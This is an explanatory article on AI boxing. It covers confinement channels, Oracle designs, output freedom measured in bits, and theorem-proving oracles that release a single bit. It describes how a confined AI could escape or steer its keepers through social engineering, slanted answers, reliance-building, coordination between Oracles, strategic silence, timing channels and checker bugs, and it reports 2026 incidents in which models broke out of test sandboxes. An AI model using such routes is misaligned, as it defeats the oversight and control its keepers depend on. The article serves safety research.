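# AI boxing and the choice of task: how a confined system might get out through the work it is given

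## What an AI box is and what counts as getting out

AI boxing means running an AI system that may not be trustworthy inside a setup, called the box, that leaves it only a few known, narrow ways to affect the outside world. Some writers call this AI containment or AI confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three terms as synonyms. In a typical proposal, the system does one limited job, such as answering questions, and people outside collect the results. Safety depends on the job as well as on how well the box confines the system, because the results have to leave the box to be used.

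AI boxing assumes that the system is capable, perhaps more capable than the people who keep it, and that its aims may differ from theirs. Ordinary computer security would probably be enough for a less capable system, and nobody would need to box one whose aims were certain to match their own. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, takes no position on how likely such systems are and holds only that nobody has shown them to be impossible. Babcock and colleagues start from the thesis that an advanced AI with almost any goal will develop certain subgoals, among them preserving itself and acquiring resources. They add that if the thesis is false, it may still serve as an upper bound on how hard the problem is. Designers therefore have reason to build a box if they cannot rule out that the system is hostile, even if they don't believe it is.

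### The parts of a box

An AI box might be a computer in a locked room, with a keyboard and a screen but no network cable or radio. An engineer types in a question, such as which of two bridge designs will last longer. She reads the system's answer, leaves the room and orders the steel.

A channel is any path by which what happens inside the box can influence what happens outside. Here the intended channel is the text on the screen. Any other path is a side channel, such as the time the machine takes to reply, which the engineer can also observe. *Boxed AI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines boxing as concerned with machine intelligences that are "allegedly safer" because they have extremely restricted channels of causal interaction with the outside universe.

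The restricted task is the limited job the system is given, together with the form its output may take. The form matters as much as the subject. "Which bridge will last longer? Answer A or B" and "Which bridge will last longer? Explain your reasoning" are different tasks, and the second lets the system send far more information through the screen.

The system in the locked room is an Oracle, meaning an AI meant to do nothing except answer questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word alongside "genie", his name for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, and Arbital's *Oracle* classes Oracles as a subtype of genies. People often assume that an Oracle sits in a box, to the point of treating the two subjects as one. They are separable. "Oracle" describes what the system is for, and "box" describes where its keepers put it; one could connect an Oracle to the internet, or box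 a system that writes software. (Computability theory has an unrelated and much more exact use of "oracle", for an imaginary device that solves a given mathematical problem instantly.)

A gatekeeper is a person who reads a boxed system's output or has the power to release it. The engineer is a gatekeeper, and so is whoever could order a network cable for the room. One person may well hold both roles. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, describes the box as cutting the AI off from the world except for limited communication with a "human liaison". It divides the challenge into whether the keepers can stop the system from acting on the world and whether they can resist being talked into letting it out.

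### Three senses of escape

Escape, in this subject, means that a boxed system gains influence its keepers did not intend. The word covers three rather different events.

In the plainest sense, a system gets out when it comes to run on, or give commands to, computers outside the box. This has happened with real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs of the AI company's Claude models. In six of the runs, a model reached the internet and then gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations, three of them in all. The task was to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner running the tests had noticed. Better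 confinement would have stopped this. The task also contributed, because the models' job was to break into computers, and the computers they could reach included real ones.

A system can also get out because someone releases it. A gatekeeper who has come to trust the machine, or to want something from it, may connect it to the outside while the physical box is still intact. Role-played experiments, with a human playing the AI, have produced such releases through conversation alone. A stronger box does little to prevent this, because the gatekeeper has the right to open it. Rules for the gatekeepers can help, for instance by requiring several people to agree to a release. Armstrong makes the same distinction when he writes that a well-designed physical box would prevent an Oracle from escaping "other than through social engineering", which means influencing the people around it.

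In the third sense, the system stays in its box but influences the outside world through its answers. Suppose the engineer's machine favours one bridge design for reasons of its own and words its reply accordingly. The engineer orders several thousand tonnes of steel for that design, so the machine has changed what gets built without using a network. Whether to call this "escape" is partly a matter of taste, since the system is still confined, but its keepers built the box to limit its influence and the box failed to do that. Armstrong recommends restricting an Oracle's output to a few permitted answers, and concedes that even this "does not prevent the OAI from manipulating us" through the content of those answers ("OAI" is Armstrong's abbreviation for Oracle AI). Armstrong also describes a slower version, in which an economy comes to depend so heavily on an Oracle that nobody dares to turn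 it off.

No physical or software barrier can prevent the third kind of escape, because the answer leaves through the channel that the keepers left open on purpose. If they close that channel, they can't use the system. They can change the task, the form of the output, what they do with the answer, and perhaps the system's aims.

### From Lampson's bill to AI containment

The problem of confining a program is older than the worry about AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data, which the program might secretly pass to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem, and he required a solution to make any program, once confined, unable to leak data.

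Lampson then sorted the ways a program might leak information into three categories. Storage channels are places, such as files, that the service can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the arrangement requires, such as the bill. The owner must receive a copy of it, and the service could encode information in the amount. Lampson estimated that a restricted form of bill would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but cutting it to zero would take more far-reaching measures. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load the program puts on a shared computer.

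Lampson gave several rules for closing these paths. Total isolation forbids the confined program to call any other program, which Lampson judged quite impractical. A milder rule allows such calls if the other program is either trusted or confined as well. Another rule, masking, has the customer determine everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, the customer works out the amount from the owner's published prices, and the service can only accept or refuse it. The operating system then has to enforce the customer's specification, for example by slowing the program down so that its timing reveals nothing. If enforcement takes too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on how much information the covert channels can carry.

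Lampson thought a trustworthy system was possible, but conceded that there is unlikely to be a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The builders of an AI box can close every side channel they have thought of, but they will not have a proof that there are no others.

Two features of the 1973 problem do not carry over to AI. Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate the right amount independently. An engineer who could calculate the right answer about the bridge would not need the Oracle, so masking, the best of Lampson's tools, is unavailable for the channel that matters most. Lampson also noted that a service can injure its customer by not performing as advertised, but he set that problem aside, partly because wrong outputs leave the customer with evidence. When nobody can readily check an Oracle's answers, that evidence may come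 late or never, and bad output becomes a danger in its own right. Lampson's fallback of limiting capacity is also weaker when the sender can choose what to send. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that the harm from a small leak is then not necessarily small.

The AI literature took up the problem around 2010. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the Oracle as one approach to making superintelligent systems safe, after the general problem had proved harder than expected, and found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. In the companion paper on risks and mitigation, Armstrong sorts the available controls into capability control, which limits what the Oracle can physically do, learn or output; motivational control, which shapes its aims; and checks meant to catch misbehaviour early.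 Boxing itself is a form of capability control. For boxing, Armstrong prefers "dumb" precautions to clever ones, because an Oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock but cannot kick down a wall without limbs.

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) made the link with computer security explicit. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked how to make a superintelligence "leakproof", and Yampolskiy set out to formalize that question as the Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem. Yampolskiy's later paper, *The AI containment problem*, repeats Lampson's rules and his distinction between legitimate and covert channels, with a text terminal replacing the bill as the example of a legitimate channel. Yampolskiy did not expect confinement to last. The protocol in these papers is meant to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

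*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) defines containment as building a container in which people can test an artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely and reliably, even when they do not know its motives. An AGI is a system that performs at about human level on most cognitive tasks. The requirement that tests be reliable goes beyond what Lampson asked for. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues observe that an air gap, the physical disconnection of a computer from all networks, does not protect the integrity of the tests or the monitoring equipment. A system could stay confined and still falsify the results that people use to decide whether to release it. They also looked at sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments for running untrusted software, and found that every major product they examined had had critical flaws discovered in the previous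 two years.

### The three parts of boxing theory

Arbital divides the theory of boxing into three parts. The first, which it calls the straightforward problem, is building sandboxes, computers and simulated environments that have no usable channel to the outside. The second is foreseeing how a system might exploit the channels that remain, especially to manipulate the human operators. The third is designing a system whose preferences give it an incentive to answer accurately and no incentive to leave the box or manipulate anyone.

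Research on sandboxes deals with systems that leave the machine, and research on the remaining channels deals with systems that persuade a gatekeeper or give a slanted answer, as in the bridge example. Designing the system's preferences would, if it succeeded, deal with all of these at once. It is also the hardest part, because anyone who could reliably build a system with no incentive to manipulate people would have solved much of the problem that led them to build a box. Armstrong nevertheless expects most of the gains from further study to come from this design work, because he thinks people probably already have a good idea of how to do physical confinement. The record of flaws in sandboxing products and the incidents of 2026 make his view of physical confinement look optimistic.

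### Why people want boxes anyway

Some writers think it is impossible to control a superintelligent system, and even advocates of boxes rarely present them as a lasting solution. Babcock and colleagues agree that containment won't work in the long term, but they want to use it while developing systems that would not need it. Such systems would have learned what people value and would help their developers find and fix their faults. Developers are very unlikely to get such a system right on the first attempt, so they need a contained place to run early versions.

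Boxing is already ordinary practice at AI companies, which test what new models can do before releasing them. Anthropic runs its capability tests without the safeguards that accompany its released models, to find out what the underlying model can do. Anthropic says this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, in response, the company now requires stronger sandboxes wherever software runs model-written code and has arranged its networks so that one breach does not by itself give access to the internet. The company also paused some of its training for two weeks while it did part of this work. These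 boxes hold systems that write and run programs, a much wider task than answering typed questions.

The other motive is to get useful work out of a system that nobody yet trusts. Armstrong argues that a safe Oracle is an easier target than a safe AI that acts on its own, because there is much less to specify and so less to get wrong. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an autonomous AI different values, but they would all describe a safe Oracle as an AI that stays in its box and answers questions accurately.

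To check the work, Armstrong also proposes that the keepers ask only questions they could answer themselves given enough time, then thoroughly verify a random sample of, say, a thousand answers. Since the Oracle cannot predict which answers they will pick, the sample gives a fair estimate of how often it is wrong, but much less assurance about any single answer. If one answer in ten thousand were false, a check of a thousand would find no errors about nine times in ten, and an Oracle with aims of its own would have good reason to save the false answer for a question that mattered. Armstrong's point about agreement is also incomplete. All the groups want accurate answers, but a question often has many accurate answers that include and omit different things, and the agreement does not settle which of them the Oracle should give.

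## Why giving an answer is already a way of acting

If a question has several accurate answers, whoever chooses among them partly decides what the keepers do next, and with an Oracle the machine makes that choice. The argument that this is a danger has four premises:

1. People will use the system's output.
2. The rules of the task would accept more than one output.
3. The system prefers some consequences to others.
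4. At least one acceptable output leads to a consequence that the keepers would reject.

If all four conditions hold, and the system can roughly predict the consequences of its outputs, it can choose the output that best serves its goals without breaking any rule. The slanted recommendation in the bridge example was such a choice.

The argument proves that the keepers' safety depends on the system's preferences, which is the dependence they built the box to avoid. Harm may not follow, since the system might happen to prefer what its keepers prefer. The argument also fails if any one premise is false, so a designer can try to make any one of them false.

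### Whether people will follow the advice

One objection to the claim that an Oracle's output will be used is that people are free to ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, accepts that they are free to do so in any single exchange but asks whether this protects them over a long relationship. He gives the example of a driver who asks for directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later, the driver can't work out the route alone.

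The model follows one number, ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. At ε = 0 the advice changes nothing, and at ε = 1 the adviser in effect acts through the person. After each round, ε changes by this rule:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. The Oracle's reward is the user's approval, and users who rely on it more approve more. In each round, the Oracle can give the most helpful answer (η = 0) or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance.

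Oberman works through a case in which reliance does not fade. The reliance-building answer lowers approval by 0.1 at once and closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance, and each round counts for 95% as much as the round before. For a user who starts with no reliance, one such answer adds 0.01 of approval to every later round. In a session of 15 rounds, those additions total about 0.097 after discounting, which is less than the 0.1 lost, so the Oracle does best by answering straight. With the same Oracle and the same reward, the total in a session of 16 rounds is 0.102, so the Oracle does better by building reliance.

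A safety check on individual answers misses the Oracle's growing influence over the person it advises. If ε is the most that a single message can currently shift the person's behaviour, then certifying at launch that no message exceeds the current ε is true by definition, and it stays true as ε rises. Oberman finds that capping ε limits how much control the person can later lose, provided the conversation cannot loosen the cap. Wiping the Oracle's influence at short intervals removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure reverses what the advice has already changed.

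These are theorems about a deliberately simple model, and the numbers in the example are invented. The model also leaves out people who use the advice to form a different plan, as a driver might guess from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead. Still, it shows that "you can always ignore it" applies only to individual answers, since keepers who ignored every answer would have no use for the Oracle.

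### Whether the system cares what happens

A system with no preferences about the world would have no reason to choose an answer for its effects. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that developers could train such a system. They write that earlier work on Oracles tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas they propose training the AI inside the box so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

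The paper's Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so the Predictor treats the goals people express in text as facts to explain rather than adopting them. No training step depends on what happens after someone uses an answer, a property the paper calls consequence-invariance. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of publishing its own forecast, but training never favours it for causing any particular effect.

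Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, and the paper's main theorem bounds the chance of that:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Predictors fall into groups by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny, because a dangerous Predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards that pattern.

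The paper does not measure either quantity, and it gives requirements for labelling the data but no finished method. Its argument is also limited to harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction, so it is least reassuring when a large decision depends on one answer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from the nonprofit behind the work, adds that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of larger agents built on top of the Predictor. A critical post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, expresses doubt that the training method would work and predicts that, if it did, the resulting system would have the same alignment failures as an agent.

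The proposal is a serious answer to the premise about preferences, but only for systems trained in this way. LawZero points out that today's most powerful systems first learn to imitate human text and then get rewards for answers that users approve of. Because a user's approval is a consequence of the answer, nobody can rule out the premise for these systems, and keepers who box one have to plan as if it were true.

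### Perfect walls and one bad answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the AI is perfectly confined and can affect the world only through its answers, then shows how an answer could still lead to its release. In the paper's model, a person asks a question and the Oracle chooses one output from the list o₁, o₂, ..., oₙ, e. The episode ends after any of the ordinary outputs, o₁ to oₙ. If the Oracle chooses e, some chain of events eventually leads someone to release it. Release brings the highest possible reward, so any intelligent Oracle chooses e.

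The conclusion follows directly from the assumptions, so the model is useful mainly for showing what a designer could change. The designer could take e off the list, which leads to the low-bandwidth Oracle described below, or make e worthless to the Oracle. The paper's counterfactual design does the latter by rewarding the Oracle only when nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that an Oracle has unlimited intelligence, a wish to escape and an output like e, though they don't claim to know that a real Oracle would have such an output. They make these assumptions because they see no good way to estimate how capable such systems will become, how easily answers can manipulate people, or how careful the users will be. A design that is safe against the worst Oracle is also safe against a weaker one.

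Because the model assumes that e is on the list for every task, it cannot rank tasks by how likely they are to include it, which someone choosing a task needs to do. The assumption also makes it harder to trust any list of safe answers, because the people who approve the list are less intelligent than the Oracle. The only bad outcome in the model is release, so an Oracle that stayed in its box forever while steering its keepers' decisions would count as a success.

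Many questions have no answer like e. If a machine is asked for the length of a plank, no number it gives will lead anyone to set it free, and the worst outcome is a badly cut plank. This is the reason for choosing tasks carefully. But the keepers have to know that every answer they would accept is harmless. That is easy to know about the plank, but hard for any question they would need a superintelligence to answer. They may not even agree on what counts as harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives the case of advice that would let a defender sabotage an attacker, and raises the question of which of the two the AI should favour.

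### Measuring output freedom

The argument assumes that the task's rules would accept several different outputs. The more outputs they would accept, the more the system is left to choose. This output freedom can be measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. If the rules would accept n outputs, the output freedom is log₂ n bits. About 1,000 acceptable answers leave the system about 10 bits, because ten two-way choices give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

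A long answer can leave the machine no freedom. The product of two 500-digit numbers runs to about 1,000 digits, but only one string of digits is right, and an ordinary computer can check it. A short answer to a hard question may leave more freedom. If an engineer asks which of two bridge designs will last longer and can't check the answer, she would accept either one, so the machine has one bit of freedom. "Acceptable" means whatever the keepers would in fact accept, including wrong answers they can't catch. Better checking therefore reduces output freedom even when the question stays the same.

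Here is the measure applied to four tasks, with invented but modest figures:

| Task | Example | Acceptable outputs | Output freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open advice | A 500-word report in which 50 of the words each have one equally good substitute | 2⁵⁰, about a million billion | 50 bits, and more if the system also chooses what to discuss |
| A design | A bridge with 10 dimensions, each of which could take any of 8 values | 8¹⁰, about a billion | 30 bits |
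| A choice between two policies | Build trams or widen the roads | 2 | 1 bit |
| A yes or no that the keepers can test | Will this bolt hold ten tonnes? | 1 | 0 bits |

Even when a question has only one right answer, the system usually still has a choice, because it can decline to answer. The question about the bolt then has two acceptable outcomes, the right answer and silence, so the system can convey one bit by choosing between them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* compares an Oracle limited to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" with one that may give a probability to three significant figures. The first can convey about 1.6 bits per question and the second about 10. Armstrong considers the second riskier, though he notes that it may need fewer follow-up questions.

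Follow-up questions matter because the bits in each answer add up. If nobody can check the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions, the system has 20 bits to use and can choose among more than a million sequences of replies. Keepers who allow fewer bits per answer but ask more questions may leave the system with as many bits as before.

Output freedom measures the number of possible answers without accounting for what depends on them. A choice between two policies scores a single bit, less than one hundredth of what a careless paragraph might allow, but it could still be the more dangerous task. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* illustrates this with an imaginary conversation. Alice, who thinks question-answering systems are safe, responds to Bob's objections by restricting her Oracle step by step until it gives only a few bits. When Bob asks what anyone could do with so little,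 Alice suggests asking which of two policies would be better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob replies that if the builders got the system's goals wrong, any answer might be steering the future towards a hostile AI. Alice has reduced the number of possible answers to two but increased the consequences of choosing between them.

### The low-bandwidth Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth Oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its keepers know or strongly suspect to be safe. In the most extreme version, it answers a single question with yes or no, and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either answer would lead to its release. For more general questions, the keepers estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permit only shorter ones, but the paper gives no method for making that estimate.

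The reward has to be set up so that the Oracle tries to be right. Suppose the list names the companies on a stock exchange and the question is which share will do best over the next week. At the end of the week the keepers rank the companies, and the reward is

(number of companies − rank of the chosen company) ÷ (number of companies − 1)

The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Some questions allow no such ranking, because nobody would see how the rejected options would have turned out. If the Oracle is choosing a research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding another project drawn at random from the list, and rewarding the Oracle according to the difference between the two projects' results. The keepers can judge this difference entirely subjectively, but they have to pay for the second project.

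The reward also has to be episodic, meaning that it depends only on the current question and not on later events. An Oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions could give a series of answers, each harmless by itself, that together bring about its release. If it cared only about the reward for the current answer, it would gain nothing by using that answer to set up a later one. Developers can train the system with an episodic reward, but they would also need to know that the trained system cares about nothing beyond that reward.

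Using a separate Oracle for each question does not always avoid the problem. In the paper's example, the keepers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs 10 bits. They consider asking one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This works if they can check the first half before going on, because they can run the first Oracle, reward it and shut it down before doing the same with the second. If they can only check the complete answer, each Oracle can contribute half of a dangerous 10-bit message. Both would gain from the release that follows, so each has a motive to do its part even if the two never communicate.

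The keepers are satisfied that each of the 32 possible 5-bit messages is safe. But they will read the messages in pairs, and nobody has examined the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs. Some pairs could be harmful even if every message is harmless alone, just as harmless words can form a harmful phrase. With a third Oracle there would be 32,768 combinations. The paper concludes that the best questions for this design break down into small parts that the keepers can verify one at a time.

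A comment on Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* (2017) extends the worry to the counterfactual Oracle. If an Oracle that got free would then free the others, an answer might raise the odds of release for all future Oracles. An Oracle that expected this could have an interest in what happens after its own episode ends.

### Choosing the acceptable answers at random

Someone has to approve every entry on a list of safe answers, and nobody could do that for a billion bridge designs. In *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), Simon Fischer proposes a way to reduce output freedom without examining the outputs. The Oracle is very good at finding outputs that score well on a stated objective, but it may choose among them for its own reasons. Its keepers set a passing score and would accept any output that reaches it. Fischer assumes that only a very small fraction of the passing outputs are dangerous,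 reasoning that a dangerous output has to be picked for a hostile purpose and does not arise by accident.

The keepers then disqualify most outputs at random. They choose a number m and a random hash function, which assigns one of m numbers to every possible output, and accept only outputs with one particular number. The Oracle has to find an output that passes and also has the right number, and the keepers can check both. Suppose that a billion designs pass, a thousand of them are dangerous, and m is a million. About a thousand passing designs will have the right number, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most one in a thousand. This reduces output freedom from 30 bits to 10 without anyone knowing which designs are dangerous.

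A larger m leaves fewer survivors. When m is close to the number of passing designs, only about one remains, so the keepers are in effect drawing a passing design at random. Fischer notes that this approximates a quantilizer, a proposed kind of AI that picks at random from the best few per cent of its options rather than seeking the very best.

To choose m, the keepers need a rough idea of how many outputs pass and how many of those are dangerous, and Fischer admits it is unclear how to get one. If m is too large, no passing output survives and the Oracle has no answer to give. The keepers will be tempted to lower m and try again, so a deceptive Oracle could stay silent until m was low enough for a dangerous output to survive. Fischer suggests comparing the replies of several Oracles, but concedes that this fails if all sufficiently capable Oracles stay silent on the same questions. A commenter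 named Lucius observed that choosing whether to answer gives the Oracle one bit per query in any case, and thought that it could maybe conquer the world with a kilobyte of such bits (about 8,000 queries).

Another commenter, Gwern, disputed the assumption that dangerous outputs are rare. In Gwern's example, an Oracle plans a project to cure cancer and leaves out a routine security precaution because nobody asked for it. The plan contains nothing hostile, but the gap lets outsiders obtain a copy of the Oracle and strip out its safety training. There are far more ways to be insecure than to be secure, so a plan drawn at random from those that pass will probably have a similar gap. Fischer replied that this is a different kind of danger, because random selection removes the superhuman adversary. In Fischer's view, the remaining dangers are ordinary accidents and human attackers, and ordinary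 precautions, such as keeping the Oracle's computer off the internet, work against them.

Fischer's and Gwern's points are both valid. Fischer's method makes the chosen output about as dangerous as a typical passing output, but in Gwern's example the typical passing output is already dangerous. Another comment gave a more general version, in which a steam-age inventor receives plans for a nuclear power plant and nobody mentions radioactivity.

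Gwern also argued that a hostile Oracle would need only a single bit if it could use that bit to choose between two standard components, one with a worse security record. A reply pointed out that Fischer's method does not offer that choice. If two outputs survive, the Oracle chooses between two complete plans that the draw happened to leave, and it cannot choose which detail they differ on. Fischer agreed and remarked that measuring optimization in bits is "a lot more subtle than it appears at first sight".

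The method is weakest for ambitious tasks. Fischer says it would go badly if someone asked the AI in charge of a paperclip factory for 10³⁰ paperclips, because any plan on that scale is dangerous whoever chooses it. One commenter thought the same of most plans large enough to end the danger from AI, since they involve technology that could also be used to take over the world. The method also needs a task whose results are easier to check than to produce. The commenters were most comfortable using it to get a formal proof of a theorem, which a simple program can check.

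## The most restricted task: theorem proving that releases one bit

A formal proof is a proof written out so completely that a computer can test every step against the axioms and the rules of logic. The testing program, called a proof checker, accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, which makes theorem proving a natural task for a boxed AI. It is also the task Alice arrives at in her conversation with Bob, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital.

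### How Alice gets from a few bits to one

When Alice limits her Oracle to an answer of a few bits, it can no longer argue or explain. Bob objects that it can still choose when to answer. If it may reply at any second within an hour, and somebody notes the time, its choice among 3,600 moments can convey nearly 12 bits on top of the answer itself. Alice removes those bits by fixing the time of the reply.

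The Oracle still gives an answer, and Bob's objection still stands that even a choice between two policies might steer the future towards a hostile AI. Alice replies that the Oracle can't coordinate with AIs that nobody has built yet, but Bob says it can. Even if Alice were right, the keepers could not tell whether the Oracle had picked the worse policy.

In Alice's last proposal, the provability oracle, the system no longer gives advice. The keepers choose a theorem in advance and write it in the language of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a short list of axioms from which nearly all of mathematics follows. The system tries to write a proof and passes it to a checker. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is correct and 0 otherwise, and thermite then destroys the checker and the proof inside it.

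The keepers choose the theorem, so the system has no say in the subject. A checker tests the proof, so the system can't produce a 1 for a theorem that has no proof. Reducing the proof to one bit and burning the rest hides how the proof is written, which the system has a surprising amount of freedom to choose. Suppose a proof relies on 20 intermediate results that could come in any order. There are 20! possible orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so the order alone can carry about 61 bits, and the checker would accept every version. A mathematician who read the proof would receive those 61 bits, but Alice's keepers see only the checker's one bit.

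The system can choose whether to supply a proof only if the theorem has one, so it controls at most one bit of output. Bob grants that the complete design might work and objects only that it is now useless, which concerns its value rather than its safety.

An output of 1 means that the theorem follows from the axioms, but a 0 means only that the system provided no correct proof. It may have failed to find one or withheld it, or the axioms may not settle the theorem either way.

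Alice tries to restore some usefulness by letting the system suggest theorems as well as prove them. It might propose the outline of an AI that keeps its goals as it builds its successors. The checker would still guarantee that every suggested theorem had a correct proof. But there are infinitely many provable theorems, and the system would now choose which ones people see. If there are a million theorems the keepers would find worth reading, the system can send about 20 bits with each suggestion. Bob is especially worried about Alice's example because people would use the framework to build AI, and a theorem about it can be true without revealing the flaw that makes it dangerous.

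### Questions with only one acceptable answer

In 2022, Simon Fischer looked for other questions that an untrusted system could answer through a checker. He wanted to use an AI with the wrong goals for a pivotal act, Yudkowsky's term for an action with a large positive effect on the very long-run future, such as ending the danger from unsafe AI. Fischer would let only provably correct answers to formally specified questions out of the box. Each question would then determine its answer in advance, so the system could give only that answer or none. Fischer notes that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had suggested something very similar.

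Many questions besides "does this theorem have a proof?" fit the pattern. Take the question of whether a round trip through fifty given towns can be shorter than 1,000 kilometres. If the answer is yes, the system can show the checker a short enough route, and the checker adds up the distances. Computer scientists call such evidence a certificate. They call the class of yes-or-no questions for which a quick check can confirm every yes NP. ("Quick" means that the time for the check grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.)

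A "no" answer is harder to confirm. There are about 3 × 10⁶² round trips through fifty towns, and there is no obvious short proof that all of them are too long. Fischer's extension handles this with interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a much weaker verifier.

In a standard illustration, a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look the same to her, and a stranger insists that one is red and the other green. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the stranger whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the stranger could only guess, and would answer correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, she has good reason to believe that the colours differ, though she still can't see the difference.

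The method depends on the verifier's private coin flips, because a verifier whose questions are all predictable gains nothing from the conversation. With private randomness, the verifier can check answers to every problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. This class of problems, called PSPACE, includes perfect play in generalized versions of many board games. The verifier has to accept a very small chance of error, which it can reduce by asking more questions.

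If the keepers can confirm a no, they can extract a whole design from the system without letting it choose which one. They accept only the shortest design that meets the specification or, if several are equally short, the first of those in dictionary order. Suppose designs are strings of four binary digits and only 1011 and 1101 meet the specification. The keepers find 1011 one digit at a time.

| Question | Correct answer | The design so far |
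|---|---|---|
| Does any passing design begin with 0? | No | 1 |
| Does any begin with 10? | Yes | 10 |
| Does any begin with 100? | No | 101 |
| Does any begin with 1010? | No | 1011 |

The system proves the yes by showing the checker a passing design, and it proves each no through an interactive proof. If the keepers instead took silence for a no, the system could still choose the design by staying silent at the second question, which would leave them with 1101. When both answers need proof, silence only stops the search.

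The result can be as long as the keepers like and still leave the system no freedom in what it contains, just as the product of two 500-digit numbers has only one correct value. It may still be unsafe to build. As with Fischer's random draw, no hostile mind has picked it out, but ordinary dangers remain. The keepers also need a mathematical definition of what they want. Fischer calls this the main obstacle, because nobody has such a definition for most questions about AI safety. Fischer was also unsure how much extra work the prover would have to do to take part in an interactive proof. If it were a lot, any team careful enough to use the method would be at a disadvantage.

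### Silence and timing

Fischer points out that even when only one answer is acceptable, the system can still choose whether and when to give it.

By withholding an answer, the system can influence what the keepers ask next. If they ask for one design and get nothing, they will probably ask for a different one, and a system that could have answered the first question may stay silent because it prefers where the second leads. By answering some questions and not others, it could lead them step by step to a plan it likes, even if every answer it gave was correct. The keepers cannot forbid silence, since an honest system will also fail to answer some questions. Fischer considers this a potentially fatal obstacle to the whole approach.

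One remedy is for the keepers to shut down or modify any AI they suspect of holding back. They can also give several AIs problems of varying difficulty and look for one that fails where it should succeed. This requires knowing roughly how hard each problem is, and Fischer does not think the method will be completely safe until people can predict difficulty reliably.

The other remedy is to settle the questions beforehand. The keepers write down their first question and what they will ask next, depending on whether they get an answer. The system can still choose its path through this plan by staying silent, but only among paths that the keepers have already examined. Examining them all may take a long time, because a plan of ten questions, each ending in an answer or in silence, has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endings. Fischer's own, more basic doubt is that writing such a plan for a pivotal act requires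 already knowing how to carry one out with a powerful enough problem-solver, and people may not know that.

Timing is easier to handle. The keepers set a deadline and release nothing before it, even if the proof arrives in the first minute. If there is no answer by the deadline, they treat that as a refusal. This applies Lampson's remedy for timing leaks to a prover. Fischer thinks a fixed release time will probably work, provided the sandbox guarantees that silence and timing are the only choices left. That condition may be the hardest part of the design to meet if Lampson was right that nobody can be sure of having found every channel.

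### What else could go wrong with a theorem prover

An online discussion in 2022 was about a looser version of the task, in which an AI receives a formal statement and returns a full proof. The person who raised the question thought of four risks. The AI might find bugs in the checker instead of proving anything. People might use it to do harm, such as breaking cryptography. The AI might learn about the outside world and shape its proofs to influence it, perhaps to get more computing power or easier questions. Or the AI might be harmless as described but become dangerous after a small change.

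The replies added others. Training might produce a system with preferences about the real world, not only about theorems. Some true answers could be dangerous to know, such as answers to open physics questions that made terrible weapons easy to build. People might also come to depend on proofs that only the AI could follow, or on more proofs than they could check, until a bad one made something important fail. One participant thought this last danger very mild compared with the risks from other AI models.

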